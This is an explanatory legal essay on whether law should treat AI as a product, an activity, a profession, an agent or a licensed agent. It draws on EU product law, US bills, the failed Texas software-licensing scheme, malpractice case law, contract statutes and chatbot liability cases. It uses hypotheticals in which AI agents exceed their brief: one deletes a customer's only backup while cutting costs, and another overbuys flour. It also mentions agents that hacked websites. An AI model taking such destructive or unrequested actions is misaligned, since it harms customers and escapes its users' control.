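# Why lawmakers treated AI as a product rather than an activity or a licensed agent

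## The legal categories lawmakers could choose from

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called AI agents "a product" at a hearing on 30 September 2026, although the hearing was about agents that had hacked government websites and outside companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal from a person and uses software tools to take a series of actions towards it, with little or no approval of each step. Ordinary products, such as toasters, don't do this. Lawmakers still have to put AI into a legal category, and they built the existing categories for other things. The category, or framing, determines who has legal duties, when someone checks that those duties are met, and who pays for harm. Lawmakers could treat AI as a product that its maker must make safe, an activity that a firm may carry on under conditions,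 or the work of a profession. They could also treat the system as an agent acting for a person or company, or go further and license the system itself, as governments license drivers.

Lawmakers often treat AI as a product, but not always. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) follows the Union's general scheme for product-safety laws. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill of September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Hawley, a Republican, sponsored it with Richard Durbin, a Democrat. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, suggested the same treatment at a Senate hearing that month, according to the law firm Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran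 introduced in the summer of 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). This would be a continuing duty on the company, not one tied specifically to the moment of sale.

### Five framings and their everyday parallels

When the law treats something as a product, duties fall mainly on the maker and cover design, testing and warnings. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) takes this approach to consumer goods in general, filling gaps left by more specific laws. Firms may sell only safe products, defined as those that present no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Before selling a toaster, its maker must analyse the risks and draw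 up technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. If the toaster proves dangerous, a withdrawal stops stock in the supply chain from reaching customers, and a recall brings back the toasters customers already have.

Nuclear regulators are mainly concerned with how a power plant is run, rather than with the thousands of products in it. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, explains that British law prohibits anyone from operating a reactor without a site licence. Before granting one, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must be satisfied with the safety case for the installation, the suitability of the site and the applicant's ability to comply with the licence conditions. ONR's *The Delicensing Process for Existing Licensed Nuclear Sites* adds that it can later revoke the licence, and that using the site for licensable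 activities without one is an offence. The American regulator, the NRC, traditionally required one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it, and in 1989 added a route that combines them. Lawmakers could likewise require separate permissions for training an AI model and offering it to the public. They could also regulate an activity without licensing it, as the Kill Switch bill would by imposing a duty.

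A surgeon's duty is personal. Surgeons must pass exams and join a professional register, whose keepers can suspend or remove anyone who proves unfit. A patient who sues must show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a competent member of the profession, and that this caused the injury. Lawmakers could apply this framing to the engineers who build an AI system or to the doctors and lawyers who use one. Some have used it mainly to exclude AI from the professions. The GUARD Act, a bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed in April 2026, would make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor professionals, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

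Treating AI as an agent borrows from employment law and the law of representation. A principal, such as an employer, is responsible for what an agent does within the job and is bound by the contracts the agent is authorised to make. For most jobs, the employer hires, supervises and dismisses the employee, and no public authority tests them. Someone injured by an employee can recover from the employer without showing that the employer was careless, but must show that the employee committed a legal wrong. LawAI, a research institute, points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an AI agent can commit a wrong only if it had a legal duty to break, whereas existing law gives duties to people and companies. Courts could instead treat the AI's actions as if a human had done them, but LawAI objects that this may hide real differences between humans and AI systems.

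A licensed driver has passed a test, owes other road users reasonable care and can lose the licence for driving badly. If software held the licence, the system itself would have to pass the test and could lose the licence. But software owns nothing, so it could not pay compensation. A lawmaker would have to name a person or firm to pay, or give the system legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, duties and assets in its own name, as companies do.

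| Framing | Parallel | Who carries the duty | When someone checks | What an injured person must prove | What an authority can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Toaster | Chiefly the maker | Before sale, and after a major change | A defect, damage and the link between them | The product, from shops or from its owners |
| Activity | Running a nuclear plant | The firm that runs it | Before the start if the law requires a licence, then throughout | Harm from the activity; often carelessness as well | Permission to carry on |
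| Profession | Surgeon | The practitioner | On entry, then mainly after complaints | Care below the professional standard, which caused the harm | The right to practise |
| Agent of a principal | Employee | The principal, for acts within the job | When the principal chooses | A legal wrong by the agent in the course of the work | Usually nothing; the principal can dismiss the agent |
| Licensed agent | Licensed driver | The system in name, with someone else to pay | Before it takes up the role, and after serious incidents | Conduct below the standard for the role, which caused the harm | The system's own licence |

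### Preventing harm and paying for it

Calling AI a product can bring in either of two bodies of law. *The AI Act and its impact on product safety, contracts and liability* (de Graaf and Veldt, 2022) distinguishes product-safety law, which aims to prevent death, injury and property damage, from product liability, which compensates people once the damage has happened. If a toaster gives electric shocks, a safety authority can take it off the market before anyone is hurt, but the withdrawal doesn't compensate victims, who have to sue.

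Much of the work of preventing harm happens in the conformity assessment, a check before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. It typically covers the design, manufacturing controls, technical documentation and testing, according to the British government's guidance *Product safety law* (2019). Depending on the product, either the maker or an independent body carries it out. After the sale, the maker must monitor how people use the product and report any risks. Someone injured by an unsafe product can sue even if they didn't buy it.

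The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) links product safety law to product liability. It counts software as a product and requires a judge to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

This European form of product liability is strict. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not carelessness, and the maker cannot escape liability by showing that it took every reasonable care. A negligence claimant must also prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, which can require evidence of what the engineers knew and which tests they skipped. Most of that evidence is in the defendant's files. Professional liability is negligence measured against the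 standards of the profession.

Strict liability under the European directive still allows some defences. A maker can escape liability by proving, for instance, that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The legal scholar Kostina Prifti, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, describes the regime as one without exceptions, which is right only in that a maker cannot escape liability by showing it took care.

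Prifti gives a more useful explanation of why the law treats goods and services differently. A factory makes the same article repeatedly, so a court can judge the result against a standard. A surgeon's results vary with skill and with the patient, so a court judges the process instead. Prifti argues that AI is closer to a service, because building and testing a model still depends heavily on the developers' skill. Petruta Pirvan, a privacy consultant writing for the IAPP, a professional association, adds that results also vary with the data, the setting and the people who deploy the system. She favours a mixture of product liability and professional negligence. The argument about skill is weaker than it seems, because designing a car also takes skill and carmakers face product liability. A company can also copy a finished model more exactly than a factory can reproduce a physical product.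 Pirvan's point is harder to answer, since identical copies can behave differently when different people deploy them.

The choice of category does not settle the standard of fault, either. International conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for accidents, so strict liability can apply to an activity as well as to a defective product. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has asked the US Senate to apply this to AI by treating the development of advanced systems as an "abnormally dangerous activity". By contrast, the bill that Hawley announced the day before his hearing would hold AI firms liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

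### What a licence can attach to

Licensing forbids people from doing something until an authority grants permission, which it can limit, suspend or withdraw. Most products need no such permission. Once the maker has completed the required assessment and applied the mark, it can sell the product without further checks by a regulator. People who call for "licensing AI" therefore want something stricter than ordinary product law, but they may mean different things by it.

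Lawmakers could license a firm, a particular model or a human professional. British nuclear site licences, for example, go only to corporate bodies, which cannot transfer them, and the regulator attaches whatever conditions it thinks necessary. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer would need permission to operate at all, and losing it could stop all its licensed work. A licence for a particular model is narrower. The authority examines one system before release, and if it refuses a licence, the company can still offer its other systems. Licensing a professional, such as the engineer who signs off the system or the doctor who relies on it, controls that person and may leave the software itself unexamined.

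Licensing the system itself authorises software to fill a role that the law otherwise reserves for qualified humans. This differs from licensing a model, although an authority tests software in both cases. A licence to practise would make a medical program a doctor in law, which permission to sell it does not. It would also raise questions that never come up with people, such as whether one licence covers a million copies and whether it still applies to a new version.

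The grounds for revoking a licence matter as much as the test for granting it. The U.S. Code's *Revocation of licenses* lets regulators revoke a nuclear licence for a material false statement in the application, or for later discoveries that would have justified refusing it. The second ground would suit AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

### Three properties that strain the categories

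EU lawmakers included goals, learning and autonomy in their legal definition of an AI system, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in its July 2026 version. A system can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat switches the heating on and off without approval but never learns, while a spam filter may learn from each user's mail but does little except sort it. AI agents can have all three, and each property creates difficulties for a different part of the law.

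A system pursues goals when someone specifies the result and lets the system choose how to achieve it. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its computing bill, and the agent deletes an idle server that held a customer's only backup. Neither the maker nor the company specified that act. To bring a product claim, the customer would have to identify a defect, even though the agent did roughly what the company bought it to do. A negligence claim would depend on whether the maker or the company should have foreseen the deletion. Agency law looks like a more natural fit, since employees also choose their own means, but it raises LawAI's question of whether the software committed any wrong.

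Learning after release means that the thing the assessor examined is not the thing in use. This can happen in several ways, and they differ in who controls the change:

- The system's weights may change. Weights are the numbers inside a model, set in training, that determine how it responds to an input. If they go on changing in use, copies that were identical on the day of sale can drift apart without anyone having decided that they should.
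- The system may store memories. The weights stay as they were, but the system keeps notes from earlier tasks and consults them later. Its behaviour changes, though a person can in principle read or delete the notes.
- The maker may send an update. Here somebody has chosen the change, can test it first and knows the date on which it took effect.

Product law handles updates best. De Graaf and Veldt describe the European method, under which high-risk AI systems need an assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. A new software architecture or intended purpose requires a new assessment, according to the official text in DATUREX's *Recital 128*, which separately covers systems that adapt automatically as they learn. The distinction is understandable, because when weights shift a little every day, nobody can say when the old product became a new one. A product's capacity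 to learn does count in judging its safety under the 2023 regulation and its defectiveness under the 2024 directive. Human licensing is less strict about learning. Drivers continue to learn after the test, and the authorities mostly leave them to it on the assumption that practice improves them, which cannot simply be assumed of software.

People now commonly use AI autonomously, meaning that nobody approves each act. Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called the move from prompting language models by hand to deploying agents that operate on their own the most critical structural shift of the previous year. Autonomy weakens the professional framing most, because that framing relies on a competent person's judgement. A doctor exercises that judgement when reviewing every suggestion, but not when leaving an agent to manage prescriptions overnight. Employers, by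 contrast, already answer for acts they never approved, and the operator of a nuclear plant is in much the same position, whether or not a person was at the controls. With AI, though, one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third deploy it, so a lawmaker who regulates the activity has to decide which of them is the operator.

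## The failed attempt to make software engineering a licensed profession

A patient can sue a surgeon for malpractice, or professional negligence, because the law recognises medicine as a profession. AI developers don't belong to a legally recognised profession, and American courts have refused since 1979, with few exceptions, to treat software developers as professionals. Texas tried to make software engineering a profession by licensing engineers in 1998, but so few people took the national exam that followed that the examiners dropped it in 2019.

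### Texas and the national exam

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made software engineering a discipline in which it could issue licences. According to Communications of the ACM's *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, the board expected licensing to improve how software developers were educated and how they worked. A law review note, *Who pays the price of computer software failure*, similarly argued that licensing would require formal standards of education, and that better-educated engineers should produce fewer failures. Another argument for licensing was accountability. The Texas Legislature's *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* says that engineers are licensed partly to protect public safety and to fix responsibility for their work. That reasoning applies easily to the software in a medical device as well as to bridges.

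The board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define the standards for its exams. According to ACM (2002), ACM's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with promoting licences. Software engineers could legally get a licence only by becoming Professional Engineers, whose exams covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. ACM also objected that people would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and that the field knew too little to give that assurance.

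John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired an ACM task force on the question, gave more detailed objections in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed*, published in Communications of the ACM. Examiners typically took three years to update a test, which was too slow for computing. They used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had brought legal challenges over subjective grading. The task force doubted that such questions could measure skill with safety-critical software, and experts had not agreed on a body of knowledge for that kind of software. Almost everyone who wrote it worked for a company or the government, and most states exempted those employees from licensing.

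Several of these objections concern the licensing system of the time, which legislatures could have changed by commissioning a different exam or ending the exemption. Knight and Leveson also asked which of the many people on a software project would need a licence, but their own description of construction work suggests that only the person who authorises the design would. The missing body of knowledge was a more serious problem because no legislature could supply it.

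Texas later widened the exemption. Until 2003 it did not cover company employees who had final authority over engineering designs for products made available to the public. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 277* (2003) removed that exclusion and counted computer software among the products a company manufactures, and the Act now has the same wording. Five years after Texas began to license software engineers, it had exempted those who develop software inside companies by classing their work as a product. The board kept the power to require a licensed engineer's seal on particular products where public safety demands it. Unless it adopts such a rule, the exemption appears to cover engineers who train an AI model for the company that sells it.

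The national software engineering exam began in 2013. Ten state licensing boards had written in support of it, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers helped develop it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the council that sets American engineering exams, later announced that it would stop offering the exam after April 2019. By the time of the announcement, it had given the exam five times to a total of 81 candidates, and only 19 people had registered for the April 2018 sitting.

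One obstacle was the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first. Many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for it, as IEEE-USA pointed out and ACM's task force had warned. Most developers also had no legal need for a licence, so the low turnout suggests that few of them thought the title worth having for its own sake. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about whether compulsory licensing would have made software safer.

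### Why courts refused to recognise computer malpractice

Courts could have held software developers to a professional standard without waiting for a licence. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, explains how malpractice differs from ordinary negligence in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM. If a home inspector follows the industry's standard checklist and is sued for ordinary negligence, jurors can find that the checklist itself is inadequate. In a malpractice case against a doctor, they can decide only whether the doctor followed practices that others in the field accept.

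Jurors rarely know what those practices are, so expert witnesses usually have to describe them. Choi (2024) writes in *AI Malpractice* that a practice most of the profession dislikes can still count as acceptable if a recognised minority follows it. Professionals owe their clients loyalty as well as care, and cannot use a contract to escape liability for malpractice. In *Computer Malpractice* (1996), Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software tester, describes professional standards as higher than ordinary ones. Choi disagrees, because a profession's customs may demand either more or less than a jury would. Choi's argument is stronger, because jurors who may not question a custom cannot raise a low standard.

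The first important computer case was *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register Corp* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. A salesman from National Cash Register (NCR) studied the business of Chatlos, a telecommunications equipment maker, and recommended a computer that would perform six functions, including payroll and stock control. More than a year and a half after delivery, four of the six had never worked. Chatlos sued, and one of its claims was for "computer malpractice".

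The judge held NCR liable but rejected the malpractice claim in a footnote, which Kaner reproduces. The judge reasoned that technical complexity and importance to business did not by themselves justify greater liability, and that no sound precedent supported a new kind of claim. Although NCR's programmers had spent more than a year trying to make the system work, the judge also treated the transaction as a sale of goods, which gave Chatlos the remedies of a dissatisfied buyer.

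Another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey gave fuller reasons in *Hospital Computer Systems, Inc. v. Staten Island Hosp* (1992). A software supplier had sued a hospital for breach of contract, and the hospital answered with claims that included malpractice. The judge explained that clients place unusual trust in professionals because licensing rules and professional codes hold them to higher standards. Software suppliers had no such licence or code, so they owed only the ordinary duties of contract and tort law.

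The failure to license software developers and the failure to hold them liable for malpractice reinforced each other. Judges refused to recognise malpractice partly because developers had no licence. Knight and Leveson then counted exposure to malpractice suits among the drawbacks of licensing, since engineers would need insurance, which cost as much as $50,000 a year in some professions. They also worried that juries and insurers, rather than engineers, would define good engineering.

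Kaner counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the United States, depending on the definition. The clearest came from Indiana in 1986, when an appeals court held a programming firm to the skill of well-informed members of its "trade or profession". The firm had known it lacked the expertise for the job. In 1989 another court upheld a verdict against an accounting firm that had advised a client on buying a computer, but the court took the standard of care from the firm's own guidelines, which incorporated accountants' rules. Choi's column claims that every court to consider the question has refused to recognise software developers as professionals. That claim is too strong given the Indiana case, although the principle the court applied there covered building contractors too.

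### What injured users could still claim

Customers could still sue for breach of contract or ordinary negligence. Contract claims depended on what the seller had promised, and sellers could limit damages in the agreement. In a 1984 case that Kaner describes, a customer said that a computer was so unsuitable that no reasonable person would have recommended it, and the court let the negligence claim proceed because it did not rely on any professional standard.

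The refusal mattered most when a contract capped the damages. In a 1991 case, a Wang Laboratories employee corrupted a clinic's last backup disk while repairing its computer, destroying five years of medical and accounting records. The contract limited what the clinic could recover, and Louisiana law would have lifted that limit only for gross negligence. The court found that the clinic hadn't proved gross negligence and allowed only an ordinary negligence claim to continue. According to Kaner, courts may enforce such limits in ordinary negligence cases but reject them in malpractice cases as contrary to public policy. A malpractice claim could therefore have been worth far more to the clinic.

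### Choi's case for a professional standard

Choi thinks the courts used the wrong test. He traces the courts' list of professional traits, such as long training and a code of ethics, to early twentieth-century sociologists who were trying to describe the "gentlemanly" occupations. He would instead ask whether the work requires judgement because the underlying science is uncertain, whether competent practitioners still cause harm, and whether society needs the service despite that harm. Medicine meets this test, but plumbing does not, because plumbers largely agree on how to prevent a leak.

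Choi argues that software development meets this test for a profession. Testers cannot try every path through a large program, so even careful work leaves faults. But once a fault has caused harm, outsiders can easily mistake it for a result of carelessness.

Choi considers AI developers a closer case. They choose the structure of a neural network, prepare the training data and set the values that control how the model learns. Training then produces the model without further intervention. Developers find many of those settings by trial and error, which favours a malpractice standard. But they usually choose from a narrow range, much of the data work is routine, and they can measure a model's errors on examples held back from training. Experts might therefore come to agree on what careful work requires, and juries could then apply ordinary negligence.

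Choi also doubted in 2024 that AI had become essential to society. For now he prefers strict liability, which American law once imposed on aviation because flying was dangerous and not yet a common means of transport. Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, agrees.

Choi accepts that, given the comparison with aviation, this reason for strict liability weakens as people come to depend more on AI. His point about measurable errors suits a system that sorts images, where each test example has a right answer. It fits less well with an agent that plans its own steps in an open-ended task, because there is often no right answer to check against. Choi also notes that generative systems are much harder to test.

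The malpractice standard also depends on an established custom, and AI developers may change their methods every year. Choi replies that the standard is especially apt for fields whose science is disputed or changing fast. An expert can describe what competent developers were doing when the defendant built the system, and the rule on minority practices leaves room for disagreement. This answer works well for a field with many independent practitioners but is less convincing for the most advanced AI models, which only a handful of organisations have had the computing power to build. These organisations may each use their own methods, leaving no common practice for an expert to describe. If they all skip the same safety test, the omission becomes the custom, and a jury may not condemn it.

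Choi hopes that legal recognition would raise standards over time, because a code of ethics that reflected actual practice would help define what the law requires. So he wants recognition to come before a strong code, while many in computing assume the code comes first. But until such a code existed, companies with weak practices would benefit from the court's deference.

The standard seems to reach companies as well as individual engineers, since the defendants in all the cases described here were businesses. Kaner observes that people rarely sue individual programmers who work as employees. Even a claim based on one engineer's malpractice could reach the firm as employer. But it is hard to identify the bad decision when hundreds of people worked on a model and took data or components from others. By contrast, a licensing board that withdraws an engineer's licence knows whom it is punishing,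 but the company can give the work to someone else.

### Recent attempts to revive professional duties

Choi would let courts apply a professional standard to an unlicensed occupation. Sharma (2025), in the *Washington University Law Review*, notes that Choi stops short of advocating "proactive professionalization", or deliberately organising the occupation as a profession. Sharma's article takes up that more ambitious idea for AI engineers. Such an effort would have to overcome the obstacles that defeated the Texas scheme, above all the exemption for people who build products inside companies. Choi's own ideas may also get a wider hearing because, according to *Curriculum Vitae for Bryan H. Choi*, he has since 2025 advised the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, on its project about civil liability for AI.

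In a lawsuit filed on 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT practised law without authorisation, according to Brown in *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice*. The insurer says the chatbot's advice and documents led a woman to breach a settlement. Such a claim doesn't require software engineering to be a profession, because it relies on the rules of an existing profession, law.

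Kaner anticipated this approach thirty years ago. He warned that a software company could be sued for malpractice if it provided legal or medical services incompetently. He cited a 1995 South Carolina case about a woman who was not a lawyer but used a program to help clients complete legal forms. The court held that she was practising law, but made clear that merely selling software with blank forms was not. A chatbot that recommends what to file does much more than supply a blank form. But this approach does not help when an agent causes harm while doing work that requires no licence.

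### Acts that no engineer specified

Malpractice law can judge what engineers did before an AI agent acted. In the previous section's example, an agent deleted an idle server that held a customer's only backup. An expert could testify about whether competent developers would have tested the agent for destructive commands, limited its access or made it ask before deleting anything. The engineers could be liable for leaving out a customary precaution even though none of them chose or foresaw the deletion. If the agent had changed through learning after release, the expert could also say whether competent developers would have kept checking it.

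Courts cannot use the standard to judge the agent's own decision directly, because it compares people with other members of their profession and the agent belongs to no profession. Choi accepts that even competent AI work will sometimes cause harm. If the engineers had taken every customary precaution and the agent had still deleted the server, a malpractice claim would fail and the customer would bear the loss. Under strict liability of the kind that once applied to aircraft, the developer would pay.

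## Electronic agents in contract law since 1999

American contract law has used the term "electronic agent" for some computer programs since 1999, although it does not treat them as agents in the usual legal sense. The term appears in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

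The drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic commerce, such as rules requiring paper contracts, and to leave the rest of contract law alone. One obstacle was doubt about whether computers could make a contract that no human had seen. The drafters gave the example of a carmaker whose computer automatically orders parts from a supplier. The supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment, so no human makes or accepts an offer.

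### The program as its user's tool

The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing what it does. The definition covers the software behind an online bookshop and is broad enough to include an AI agent that shops for its owner.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person, such as one who clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* copies these rules into state law.

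A contract normally requires both sides to intend an agreement, which is a problem when only a program represents one side. The commissioners wrote in their official comments that the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so a court doesn't need to ask what the program intended. They described the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own.

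The drafters assumed that programs could only follow preset instructions, but they wrote that programs might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically" within the useful life of the Act, by learning from experience and changing their own instructions. Courts could then interpret the term "electronic agent" to recognise the new abilities.

The drafters did not explain what difference a program's ability to learn should make. On a cautious reading, a program that learns is still an electronic agent, and its contracts still bind the user. The definition supports this reading because it doesn't mention preset instructions. A bolder court might hold that such a program is no longer a tool, but section 14 might then no longer apply to it. That would bring back the doubt about machine-made contracts that the drafters set out to remove, so the cautious reading is more persuasive.

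The Act applies only to transactions, meaning dealings between two or more people in business, commerce or government. It would cover an AI agent's order for computing services but not the deletion of the idle server in the earlier example, so the customer who lost the backup would have to rely on other law.

### What agency law requires

*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by the law professor Deborah DeMott, sets out the definition of agency in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of American law on agents. Agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty.

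On this definition a program cannot be an agent. Principal and agent must both be able to hold rights and obligations, so both must be persons, a category that includes companies and governments. DeMott compares an electronic agent to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. In a textbook on agency, Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position, even for a program that acts as an intermediary.

DeMott's main reason is that a program, however capable, cannot hold rights or obligations unless the law gives it legal personality. The comparison with a typewriter, though, looks dated now that software can choose the supplier, the price and the quantity.

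Agency law also limits what an agent can do in the principal's name. Under the main rules, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent is authorised and that belief can be traced to the principal's words or conduct. In either case the principal must honour the deal. The tool approach has no such limits, because a tool does not need authority.

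An employer is not liable for injuries that an employee causes on a "frolic" of their own, outside their work. DeMott points out that users cannot make this defense when a program malfunctions, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. Treating the program as a tool can still be more lenient to users than agency law. Unlike an employee, a tool cannot commit a wrong for which someone else is liable, so the victim usually has to show that the user was careless or that the product was defective.

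### The United Nations model law

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, took the tool approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 for countries to copy into their own law. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. Unlike the American drafters, the commission wrote its rules with unpredictable AI systems in mind.

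Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. This person can be hard to identify because companies now use systems that other firms design and run. The guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user may still have a claim against the firm that supplied the system.

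The working group also considered a rule for determining what a user knew or intended when a machine made the decision. One suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, much as the American drafters had done. The commission left the question to judges because national laws vary so much.

Article 8, which is optional, makes an exception for unexpected actions. Under UNCITRAL's official text, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Without the second condition, a user could back out of any surprising deal that turned out badly. UNCITRAL made the article optional because it thought existing law could already deal with the problem and a special rule might interfere with that law.

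In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft of terms for businesses.

### Forty tonnes of flour

Suppose a bakery needs 4 tonnes of flour and tells an AI purchasing agent to find the cheapest. A mill charges less per tonne for large orders, so the agent buys 40 tonnes.

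Under the 1999 Act, the starting point is that the bakery must pay for all 40. Section 14 makes the contract valid even though nobody at the bakery saw the order. The Act protects people only from some of their own errors. If the baker had typed 40 instead of 4 on the mill's website, and the site had given no chance to correct the error, the baker could have cancelled by telling the mill promptly and returning the flour unused. The commissioners left a program's errors to the general law of mistake.

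That law might release the bakery if the mill had reason to know something was wrong, for example because the bakery had ordered 4 tonnes every month for years. Article 8 of the UN model law would lead to a similar result. But under either rule, the mill could argue that the agent made no mistake, since it found the lowest price as instructed, and that anyone who asks only for the cheapest flour should expect a bulk order.

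Now suppose the bakery had sent a human buyer with instructions to buy 4 tonnes. The buyer could not reasonably believe the bakery wanted 40, so the buyer had no actual authority to order that much. The bakery would have to pay only if the buyer had apparent authority, which depends on what the bakery had led the mill to believe.

In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a case DeMott describes, a record company told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to the revenue from each recital. The agent instead promised unconditional payment, which was standard in the music business, and the company had to honour the promise because singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. Similarly, a bakery that privately limits its purchasing manager to orders of 4 tonnes of flour could have to pay for 40 if the mill would consider that a normal order.

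*CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006) reached the opposite result. A man with an email address at Recovery Express bought scrap railcars from CSX for about $115,000, and his cheque bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, but the court held that a company email address was not enough for anyone to reasonably believe he could buy on the company's behalf. If the mill knew only the email address of the bakery's buyer, it could not make the bakery pay for the 40 tonnes.

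The two approaches differ most when the mill relies on the buyer alone. If the buyer is a program, the bakery pays even though it gave the mill no particular reason to trust the program. If the buyer is a person without authority, the mill bears the loss unless it can recover from that person. The tool rule is defensible here because the bakery can set a spending limit in advance and the mill usually can't see the program's instructions. But the bakery has no employee to hold responsible for disobeying, so it can only turn to the software's supplier, whose contract may exclude such claims.

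### Air Canada and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to false information from a chatbot. Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, according to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Air Canada's employees later told him the airline did not allow this, and that he claimed $880, the difference between the fares. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page about bereavement travel.

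Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, tribunal member Rivers replied that this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he found "remarkable". He said the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", as quoted in Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The passenger, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on the chatbot and would not have flown at the last minute had he known he would have to pay full fare, according to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

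The airline may not have meant to argue that its chatbot was a legal person. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee presented the airline's case, and apparently nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given Moffatt the information, because companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. The tribunal could therefore have reached the same result by treating the chatbot as a tool or as an employee.

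Unlike the bakery's supplier, Moffatt also had to show carelessness. According to the law firm Lerners, one element of his claim was that Air Canada had made the false statement negligently. That was fairly easy to find because the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot. It would be harder if a company had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave a rare wrong answer. Treating the chatbot as part of the website would then establish that the statement was the company's, but not that the company had been careless.

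### Workday as the employers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the alleged agent is a company. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software for recommending job applicants disadvantaged people because of race, age and disability. He argues that Workday acted as an agent for the employers who used its software. He does not allege that it was his prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The law firm Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that an employer's agent can itself count as an employer under the main federal laws against employment discrimination.

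The federal court in Northern California let this claim proceed in July 2024. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, and it relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically. The software's autonomy was a sign of how much work the employers had handed over to Workday, but it did not make the software itself an agent.

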